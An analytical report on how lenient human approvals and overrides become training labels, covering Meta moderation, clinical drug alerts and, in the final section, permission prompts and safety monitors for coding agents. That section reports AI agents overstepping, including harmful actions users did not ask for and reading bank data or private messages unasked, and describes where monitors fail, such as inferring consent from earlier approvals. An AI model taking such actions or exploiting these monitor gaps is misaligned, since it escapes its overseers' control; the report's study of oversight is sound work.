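Meta changed its content rules in January 2025. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described "recent elections" as a catalyst. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the company began allowing some criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people that it had previously restricted as harmful. It also focused its automated systems on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and began reviewing lesser ones only when a user reported them.

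A training set that spans Meta's January 2025 changes could contain labels from before them that are now too strict and labels from after them that are too lenient. If Meta removed a post in 2023 that its rules now allow, the stored label "violation" is too strict. A lesser violation that nobody reports in 2025 still breaks the rules but stays online, so it will look acceptable to anyone who labels posts by whether they are still up.

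After a rule changes, old labels can outweigh new ones for some time. Suppose reviewers removed 90% of a certain kind of post before a new rule permitted it, and none afterwards. If a share w of the training examples dates from before the change, the model gives such posts a score of 0.9w. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps flagging them until w falls below about 56%. If the rule had instead become stricter, with no removals before the change and 90% after it, the score would be 0.9(1 − w). The monitor would then let violations through until w fell below about 44%, a tolerance inherited from reviewers who had correctly applied the old rule.

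Meta said in 2022 that training its technology and reviewers is a gradual process because its policies change over time. It didn't explain then what happens to labels made before a policy change, so outsiders can't tell whether old removals affected its classifiers after January 2025.

In an earlier case, a wrong label persisted even though users kept challenging it. Facebook automatically removes posts that match a bank of prohibited images. Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that Meta wrongly added a cartoon to this bank. Users appealed against 215 removals and won 98% of the appeals, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The system used image matching rather than a learned monitor, and the error made it too strict. Lenient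 mistakes are harder to discover through appeals, since someone whose post wrongly stays up has no reason to appeal.

Meta has since begun to rely more on AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta says that its experts still train the models and that the move does not change its rules. Before deploying a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and the model must consistently do better than existing methods. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In June, Meta was replacing about half of its human reviews with large language models, according to press reports listed in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights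 Concerns* (2026).

The scam result is good evidence that a new system can catch far more than reviewers did before. The comparison with experienced reviewers is harder to interpret, because they probably make fewer careless mistakes than their colleagues but may share the same habits. Meta also does not explain how it determined which decisions were mistakes. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, called on the company to publish its test results and regularly audit how its systems actually perform.

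Fewer human reviews also mean fewer new decisions to replace outdated ones when the rules next change. This matters less for systems that read the current rules when they judge a post. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. Another is Reddit's Rules Hub, which moderators have tested in over 700 communities, according to Android Authority (2026).

### Three readings of a lenient decision

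Suppose a moderator approves a post that contains a racial slur, although the written rule prohibits slurs. The moderator may have been in a hurry and missed it, which is an error. The user may have been quoting abuse they had received, so the approval could be a legitimate exception. Or the platform may have changed its rule on slurs, so the approval was right under one version and wrong under another. The record is "approved" in all three cases, but they need different treatment.

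| Reading | Label for training | What to keep with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Error | "Violation" | The reviewer's original decision, which is needed to measure tolerance |
| Legitimate exception | "Acceptable" | The fact that justified the exception, as an input to the model |
| Changed rule | The answer under the current rule | The date of the decision and the rule that applied then |

A model can learn from an exception only if its training data include the reason for it, which here may lie in the conversation around the post. When the data lack that context, it is safer to send posts of this kind to a human.

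When a rule changes, someone has to judge both the old removals and the old approvals again. Posts that nobody reviewed don't belong in the table, because there was no decision to interpret. They should stay unlabelled until someone examines them.

Sorting the decisions can considerably change how lenient a team appears. For example, reviewers might approve 40 of 100 posts that break the letter of an old rule, which a simple count would treat as a tolerance of 0.4. A second review might then find that 15 of those approvals were errors, 15 were legitimate exceptions, and the other 10 are now permitted by a new rule. If the 60 removals were all correct and would still be correct today, there are 75 true violations, of which reviewers approved 15, so their tolerance is 0.2.

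It is not obvious who should sort legitimate exceptions from real violations. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that a subreddit's written rules rarely capture the criteria its moderators apply, which depend on familiarity with the community. A newcomer with only the written rule will probably count many legitimate exceptions as errors, while an experienced moderator will recognise them but may have grown used to real violations. Where the two disagree, someone with authority over the rule needs to decide.

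Volunteer moderators on Reddit write most of the rules they enforce, so if they consistently allow something, that can amount to a new rule. Reviewers at Meta and at the company that forbids unencrypted transfers can't change the rules this way. If they all start approving the same violation, their approvals are still errors until their company amends the rule.

A properly authorised change to a standard can still be a mistake, as NASA's O-ring waivers were. A model trained under that relaxed standard would have learned it accurately and approved the Challenger launch.

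## Clinical decision support: overridden alerts as labels

Unlike content moderators, who judge strangers' posts, physicians who override drug alerts are judging prescriptions they have just written themselves. Hospitals record large numbers of these overrides, and several research groups have trained models on them to decide which alerts physicians should see. Here, a violation is a prescription that the physician should change, and tolerance is the probability that the physician overrides a correct alert about such a prescription.

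### Predicting which alerts physicians will reject

*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) used records from a teaching hospital in Taiwan, where software checks prescriptions against the patient's recorded disease. About 3% of prescriptions set off an alert. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6,453 prescriptions, each labelled by whether the physician had accepted or rejected the alert. They trained five kinds of model on most of these and tested the models on a random fifth.

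The models' inputs were the patient's sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the hospital department and the physician's identity, which took up 227 columns of the data. The best model, a neural network, reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a randomly chosen accepted alert higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, compared with 50% for guessing.

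The 0.94 measures agreement with physicians, not patients' safety, and Poly and colleagues did not check whether the rejected alerts were correct. The model's inputs include the physician's identity, so it can learn each physician's habits. Suppose two physicians prescribe the same unsuitable drug for the same disease, and one usually heeds alerts while the other rejects nearly all of them. The model will predict acceptance for the first and rejection for the second. Because the random split put the same physicians in the training and test data, the 0.94 doesn't show how well the model would predict new physicians' decisions.

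Poly and colleagues planned to show an alert only when the model expected that particular physician to accept it. Otherwise the software would show nothing, or a note that did not interrupt the physician's work. It would still record every alert and email each physician a weekly report. The email is a safeguard because it preserves a list that someone could audit, but by the time it arrives a patient may have taken the wrong drug for several days. The researchers write that their model will reduce "the gap between real-world clinical practice and knowledge-based theory", which it would do by bringing the alerts closer to what physicians already do. They also mention using the predictions to identify physicians and departments that override alerts unusually often, so the same model would also help detect leniency.

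Liu, Kawamoto and colleagues (2022) set a stricter condition on what a model may hide. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Liu's team used about 3.5 million alerts from a US university medical centre and chose a threshold that kept at least 99% of the alerts users had acted on. The model could still have cut alerts by 54%, a result that AHRQ PSNet highlights in *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*. But the 99% condition doesn't protect correct alerts that users habitually ignored, so hiding one counts towards the 54% reduction and not as a loss.

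Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI and medication alerts in hospitals. Two of the systems were in use, and neither predicted overrides. None of the studies tested its model at an outside hospital.

### SmartCDS: hiding half of the vaccine reminders

SmartCDS, a system for vaccine reminders, did reach live use. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe building it at New York University's hospital system in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*. When a patient was due for a shingles vaccination, a reminder appeared at the side of the clinician's screen. The clinician could open an order form, override the reminder, postpone it, record a reason such as the patient's refusal, or ignore it. Clinicians responded in some way to 16% of reminders and ordered the vaccine after 5%.

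The researchers labelled each reminder by whether the clinician had clicked on it or ordered the vaccine. Clicking "override" counted as a response, so only ignored reminders were negative examples. The model therefore learned to predict whether clinicians would respond to a reminder at all. Its inputs included the clinician's role and specialty, the patient's history, and how often the clinician had responded to earlier reminders, recently and over the long term.

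Every day the system added the previous day's records to its data and retrained the model. It then took the median score of the reminders in a separate dataset as a cutoff, scored the next day's appointments, and hid the reminders that scored below the cutoff. It did not hide reminders for a patient's first primary care visit or for walk-in patients. In a simulation on past data, clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the reminders that the system would have hidden.

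The pilot ran for six weeks in early 2019, with the system on one week and off the next. The system suppressed 43.67% of potential reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccinations a week with it on and 331.3 with it off.

Nobody can observe how a clinician would have responded to a reminder that never appeared. The alternating design partly addresses this by comparing total vaccine orders between weeks when the system was on and weeks when it was off. If hiding reminders caused clinicians to forget vaccinations, the total would fall in the weeks when the system was on, though this wouldn't show which patients had missed out. The observed difference was five orders a week, based on only three weeks with the system on and three with it off. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 fewer to 50 more orders a week. The pilot therefore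 makes a collapse in vaccinations unlikely, but its results are still compatible with a loss of more than one in six.

Every reminder appears in the weeks when the system is off, so engineers can also use those weeks to have the model score reminders without hiding any, and count how many orders follow the ones it would have hidden. A bank that never examines low-scoring transactions has no such data. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians may carry habits over from one week to the next, and their response rate fell gradually over the six weeks.

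Even a perfect result would only have kept vaccinations at their previous level, when clinicians ignored most reminders. Chen and colleagues inferred from the low rate of orders that clinicians considered most of the reminders inappropriate. Some probably were, but a clinician who is running late can also ignore a correct reminder. Response rates ranged from 0% to 92% among clinicians, and past responses were the biggest factor in deciding which reminders to suppress. So clinicians who ignored reminders were likely to be shown the fewest, whether or not their patients needed the vaccine.

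### How many overrides are wrong

Someone other than the prescriber has to judge the overrides to find out how much error the labels contain. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts, many of which included such judgments. In one, Wong and colleagues (2018) followed patients in intensive care and judged about four in five overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug accompanied 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of such harm were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides.

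These labels were right four times out of five, which may not be good enough for training, because the figures imply that the inappropriate fifth of overrides accounted for more than half of the harmful events.

Whether a model would learn this error depends on how the error is distributed, so the review's breakdown by type of alert is more useful than an average. In studies that reported allergy alerts separately, reviewers judged between 83% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The figure ranged from 0% to over 80% for drug interaction alerts, and from 12% to 87.5% for renal alerts, which warn that a drug or dose is unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys.

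In an outpatient study included in the review, Nanji and colleagues (2014) reported how often clinicians overrode each type of alert and how many of those overrides were appropriate. If every alert that clinicians accepted was correct, these two figures determine the tolerance for each type. They also give the score that a model would learn if its only input were the type of alert.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts that were correct | Tolerance | Model's score |
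|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 29% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 93% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 77% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 69% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Allergy alerts and kidney alerts get almost the same score, although the kidney alerts were correct about three times as often. If a hospital hid every alert scoring below 0.25, it would remove many unjustified allergy alerts, but also hundreds of justified warnings per thousand kidney alerts. Hospitals record the type of every alert, so a model will almost certainly learn this difference in clinicians' tolerance. More detailed inputs would let the model separate some good alerts from bad ones within a type, but only where clinicians had treated them differently.

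These numbers will not hold everywhere. Reviewers judged 87.5% of renal alert overrides appropriate in the intensive care units that Wong and colleagues studied, but only 12% in the outpatient clinics that Nanji and colleagues studied. The two studies differed in their patients, the rules behind the alerts and the reviewers' criteria.

The judgements themselves may be too generous. Reviewers usually accepted an override if the physician's stated reason met their criteria, and one of the most common reasons was "will monitor". Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the physicians had then monitored the patient. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that physicians at their hospital often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past an alert they were expecting.

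Physicians can also respond appropriately to most alerts and still have a high tolerance. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all for 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate. However, only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and physicians wrongly overrode 15 of those, which is a tolerance of 0.54. The 92.4% is high mostly because the other 354 alerts were irrelevant and easy to respond to correctly. The 0.54 is rough because it rests on so few cases and the three judges often disagreed about responses. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28.

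Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, because the physician had withdrawn or changed the order. But the medical records showed that many physicians had reissued the same prescription within 48 hours. The researchers counted 355 overrides, compared with 200 in the log, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. A model trained on the log would have learned from those cases as if the physicians had followed the alerts.

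Logs can also err in the other direction, recording an override when the alert changed what the physician did. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes physicians who override an interaction alert and then stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram. An engineer would get better labels from the patient's prescriptions and tests over the following days than from the click alone.

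### Pharmacists' corrections as labels

A pharmacist who checks a prescription has less reason to defend it than the person who wrote it. Some groups therefore train models on pharmacists' interventions, in which a pharmacist found a problem and acted on it. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The training data came from a Korean hospital where pharmacists review every medication order. In 2020 they documented relevant interventions on 812 of 75,200 anticoagulant prescriptions, or 1.1%. The researchers labelled those 812 as errors and treated the rest as acceptable.

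To test the system, at least two pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant prescription on a few chosen days. At the hospital that supplied the training labels, they found errors in 12 of 466 prescriptions, or 2.6%. At two other hospitals, the rate ranged from 5.3% to 12.9%. If the true rate at the first hospital was also 2.6% in 2020, the routine reviews behind the training labels had missed about 58% of errors. Because this estimate rests on only 12 errors, the share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 75%, and prescribing may have changed between 2020 and the test in 2024. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels leave out errors that pharmacists did not recognise or record, and that the labels partly reflect one hospital's standard for when to intervene.

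The system's design limits the damage such labels can do. Besides the model, it has 44 rules about the patient's condition and 1,129 about drug interactions, which the researchers took from official labelling and reference databases. A prescription that breaks a rule gets a risk of 1, and the model's score counts only for the others. Leniency in the pharmacists' records therefore cannot weaken the rules, and at worst the model adds nothing to them.

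In the tests, the combined system flagged all 120 prescriptions in which the pharmacists found errors. It flagged between 19% and 32% of all prescriptions, which pharmacists may be able to handle because they already review every order. The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because the test periods lasted only one to five days and the pharmacists who set the reference standard had aligned their criteria in a joint session. An error that they all considered normal would not have counted as a miss.

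An earlier Canadian system gives a better idea of how much each part can contribute. Beaudoin and colleagues (2016), whose work is included in Graafsma and colleagues' review, combined written rules about antimicrobial drugs with rules a program learned from past recommendations. The written rules caught 94% of the inappropriate prescriptions, the learned rules caught 31%, and the two together caught 96%. A hospital that replaced the written rules with the learned ones would have missed most of the inappropriate prescriptions.

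Pharmacists' interventions are also rare, which makes them hard to predict without many false alarms. Graafsma and colleagues describe a model by Balestra and colleagues (2021) that identified 99% of the orders needing an intervention, but only 9% of the orders it flagged needed one.

Pharmacist interventions are more reliable labels than overrides. An intervention means that someone examined a prescription and found a specific fault in it, whereas an override may reflect fatigue or habit instead of a judgement about the alert. The lack of an intervention is much weaker evidence that a prescription was sound, as in any record where reviewers catch only some of the violations.

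### Prescriptions that look unusual

Some software is trained without anyone's verdicts. It learns which drugs physicians usually prescribe to which patients and flags prescriptions that depart from the pattern. This avoids having physicians judge alerts about their own work, but it treats every past prescription as an example of normal practice.

One such system, MedGuard, uses a list of acceptable drug-diagnosis and drug-drug pairings, which its developers derived from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national insurance database. If nothing in the patient's record justifies a drug, MedGuard raises an alert and suggests a diagnosis that would. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long test in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes MedGuard.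 The system flagged only 2.28% of prescriptions, and physicians accepted a suggestion for 56.55% of those.

Accepting a suggestion usually meant adding a missing diagnosis, most often high blood pressure, to the patient's record. These acceptances show that many records were incomplete, but they are not evidence that the drugs were wrong. A physician in a hurry could also accept a plausible diagnosis to make the alert go away, and the record would then appear to justify the prescription.

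There is better evidence that MedAware, a commercial system that also looks for outliers, finds real errors. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study at two medical centres in Boston in which the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Researchers checked a sample of the alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid.

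The same publication reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules and caused over eight times as many changes to prescriptions, but the second figure is true only per alert. According to Graafsma and colleagues, the older rules raised alerts on 37.1% of prescriptions, and 5.3% of those alerts led to a change. MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, and 43% of those led to a change. For every 1,000 prescriptions, the older rules therefore produced about 20 changes and MedAware about 2. Sheba used MedAware alongside the rules, where it catches errors that they miss and adds very few interruptions. Replacing the rules with MedAware would have lost most of the corrections.

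Systems of this kind cannot detect an error that has become common. In their study of anticoagulants, Jeong and colleagues cite research in which 24% of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, received one of the newer anticoagulants in a way that departed from its approved use. In Asia the figure was 32%, perhaps because physicians there worry more about bleeding. Yet patients on doses that are too low have more strokes and no fewer major bleeds. Software trained on these prescriptions would not flag such a dose as unusual, whereas a rule taken from the drug's official label would flag every one. NASA's system for following up anomalies had the same weakness once O-ring erosion was part of its data base.

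Software that flags unusual choices can miss an error even when most physicians avoid it. Suppose it flags any choice that physicians make in fewer than 1% of similar cases. Once 2% of physicians make the same mistake, the software treats it as normal, even if the other 98% would call it a mistake. By contrast, a model trained on reviewers' decisions with a threshold of 0.5 keeps flagging a clear violation until reviewers pass it about half the time. Detecting unusual choices is therefore a good way to catch slips, such as a drug selected from the wrong line of a menu, but not to enforce a standard that people have begun to abandon.

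### The case for silencing alerts

Hospitals have good reasons to hide some alerts. At New York University's hospitals, the number of different alerts that interrupt clinicians grew from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. In the Seoul emergency department, 93% of the sampled alerts were irrelevant to the patient, although Park and colleagues had chosen medications whose alerts physicians often overrode. Ancker and colleagues' comparison suggested that overload makes clinicians less likely to accept any given reminder. If so, removing useless alerts could help clinicians notice the useful ones.

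There is also an argument for using overrides to choose which alerts to hide. If a model correctly predicts that a physician will ignore an alert, hiding it spares the physician an interruption and leaves the patient no worse off, even if the alert was right.

This argument is sound for a single alert and a physician whose behaviour is fixed, but it is weaker over months because physicians can change. If a hospital retrains its staff or publishes new evidence about a drug, a physician who would now heed the warning no longer sees it. The argument also leaves out alternatives to hiding the alert or showing it to the same physician again. A correct alert that the physician keeps dismissing could go to a pharmacist instead, as all alerts do in Jeong and colleagues' system. They cite a study of another system in which filtering by pharmacists raised the share of useful alerts from 20.1% to 71%.

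Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians' attention recovers when they see fewer alerts. In the SmartCDS pilot, clinicians responded to a larger share of reminders when the system was on, but only because there were fewer reminders. The number of responses was slightly lower, at about 1,118 a week, so there was no sign that clinicians were paying closer attention to the reminders that remained. Three weeks may be too short for old habits to fade. MedGuard rarely interrupts physicians, yet their acceptance of its alerts still fell from 72% to 51% over the year. New departments joined during that time, and their physicians may have been harder to convince.

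The best evidence for suppression comes from a trial by Bakker and colleagues (2024) in intensive care, which Graafsma and colleagues cite. Hospitals switched off every interaction alert except those assessed as clinically relevant for intensive care, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. But the alerts were selected for clinical relevance, and the result doesn't show that a model copying physicians' overrides would have kept the same ones.

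A project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used overrides to generate suggestions for people to check. Researchers trained a model to predict overrides and extracted patterns from it as suggestions, such as that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in a hospice. VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that 76 of the 1,727 suggestions matched changes that staff later made by hand, and that clinicians' answers in interviews supported another 20. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. The other suggestions were not necessarily bad, but a system that acted directly on its predictions would have applied all of them, when people had confirmed only about one in eighteen.

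Masud and colleagues propose judging a drug-allergy alert by the patient's history. If the patient has already received the drug without harm, the alert is probably a false alarm. Clinicians at their hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of about 101,000 such alerts in 2023, so a model trained on those decisions would have had only about a thousand acceptances to learn from. But in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

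This is a better reason to hide an alert than a physician's habit, because it concerns how the patient's body responded, but it is reliable only if someone checked for a reaction. The researchers did not check, and assumed that patients had tolerated the earlier doses. Many of those doses must have followed an overridden alert, so without a check, one override would become the justification for hiding the next alert. The researchers concede that clinicians may be overriding most alerts automatically, and they want future work to search patients' notes for signs of a reaction before any software treats a past dose as proof of safety.

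## Approvals of AI agents' actions

Clinicians see an alert only when software flags an order, but many coding agents ask for permission even when nothing looks wrong. These agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Before acting, they show a prompt with the proposed command, and the developer approves or rejects it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, estimates that such prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

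Users' answers to approval prompts are attractive training data because each one pairs an action and its context with a human verdict. The vendor also gets them free, in far larger numbers than it could pay experts to produce. But nearly all the verdicts are approvals. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and an earlier figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, was 93%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent.

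Users are much less likely to approve plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Plans probably get more attention because they come less often and are easier to read than commands. But users also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

### Anthropic's test of human review

An approval rate of 97% would be harmless if nearly all requests were safe. To find out how people respond to an unsafe request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect.

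The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, which is a tolerance of 0.86. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The classifier stopped 937 commands, or 89%. Both the tester and the classifier stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

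The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

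Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. It has not listed the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they suited the classifier's rules. The testers were working outside their own projects, with nothing of theirs at risk. Developers would probably look harder if their own database were about to be deleted, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic also did not report a false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

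Anthropic's other evidence answers some of these objections. The company examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users were working on their own projects, but they chose which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside firm, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

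In other studies, people did better than the testers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with a redesigned one. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions.

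These participants had little to do except review, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. The testers had to read commands in the middle of other work, as developers do. Tolerance therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the setting. The highest of these figures is 0.86.

### What a monitor trained on the testers would have done

If Anthropic had trained a monitor to imitate the testers, and the monitor treated the planted commands as one kind of case, it would have given each a score of 0.136, the share that testers blocked. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have allowed all 1,053 commands, including the 143 that testers blocked.

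The testers may have recognised some kinds of dangerous command much more often than others, and the monitor would catch those kinds. But it flags a kind only if testers blocked it more than half the time. Because testers blocked 143 commands, the kinds it flags must contain fewer than 286 commands in total. The monitor would therefore catch less than 28% of dangerous commands even in the best case, compared with the classifier's 89%.

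A lower threshold could fix the monitor, as it could when reviewers miss every kind of violation equally often. If testers rejected harmless commands 3% of the time, about as often as ordinary users reject prompts, dangerous commands would still score more than four times as high. A threshold of 0.1 would then stop all the dangerous commands and very few others. But that threshold would fail if the model's inputs included the number of earlier prompts. Dangerous commands would then score about 0.17 early in a session and 0.05 late, so the monitor would reproduce the effect of the testers' fatigue and start letting these commands through after 50 prompts.

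Real logs would be harder to learn from, because dangerous commands are rare. If they made up one prompt in 1,000, a log of 100,000 prompts would contain about 3,000 rejections, of which only about 14 would be of dangerous commands. The rest would be of harmless commands that users disliked for other reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting the agent's whole approach, but a log that records only "rejected" does not make this distinction.

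Imitation can also improve on the reviewers, as it did with Goldberg's psychologists. Yan's results show how much this depends on the way an organisation asks for permission. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, such as spending money, and then answered prompts only where the rule was "ask".

| Action the user had not asked for | Approved when every action had a prompt | Approved when users had set rules first |
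|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| **Blocked by a monitor that follows the majority** | **6 of 7** | **1 of 7** |

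Both groups saw the same descriptions of the same actions. A monitor trained on the first group's answers would block 86% of the overreach, although the group blocked about 60%. One trained on the second group's answers would block 14%, although that group refused a third of the prompts.

Part of the difference arises because people who had set a rule of "never" got no prompt, so the strictest answers are missing from the second group's log. But even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, that group let through 60% of the overreach. The groups were small, and the figure for the public post is close to half, so the exact counts could easily change. An engineer with only the second log would still see no sign that a different permission system would have produced nearly the opposite labels.

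### How the deployed monitors are built

The classifier that blocked 89% of the planted commands follows written instructions and, as far as Anthropic has described it, did not learn from anyone's approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the March post. The instructions explain how to work out what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. They include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversibly destroying data, sending internal data outside or switching off logging, along with a short list of exceptions. Users can edit the rules and list the systems they trust.

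The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and errs on the side of blocking, and the second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged. Adding the second stage cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

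OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a second AI agent that reviews any request to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. This reviewer follows a written policy that anyone can read, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Kiro's reviewer is also a language model, currently one of Anthropic's.

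There is no public evidence that any deployed agent monitor learned from approval logs. But companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so some monitors could have, and a vendor that has the logs could start at any time. Approvals can also influence these monitors in other ways.

One way reviewers' leniency can affect the results is through the tests. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If an employee wrongly approved an action and nobody noticed, it could not enter the test set. This is the selective-labels problem again, so the 17% rate covers only the kinds of overstepping that people recognise. With so few cases, the true rate even for those could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

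OpenAI's measure of convenience depends on approvals more directly. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Refusing a dangerous request that a user had wrongly approved would lower this score. An engineer who adjusted the policy to raise the score could therefore make the reviewer adopt users' leniency without training a model. OpenAI guards against this by testing safety separately on synthetic cases, where the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions.

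A monitor can also pick up leniency during a session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. In those cases it treated one approval as a precedent, much as NASA's managers treated a safe flight. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

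Codex's overrides are narrower. A user can overrule the reviewer's denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

### "Always allow" rules

The simplest way to turn an approval into policy is to save it as a rule, which requires no machine learning. Many agents let users do this so that they don't have to answer the same prompt again. For instance, a developer tired of approving a Python test can allow every command that starts with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, this rule permits almost anything.

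A saved rule generalises much more aggressively than a learned monitor that follows the majority, because it needs only one person's decision and covers commands nobody has seen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

These rules are common and broad. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed any shell command. The share of users with a rule was growing by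 about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed all commands starting with "python". One person had always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

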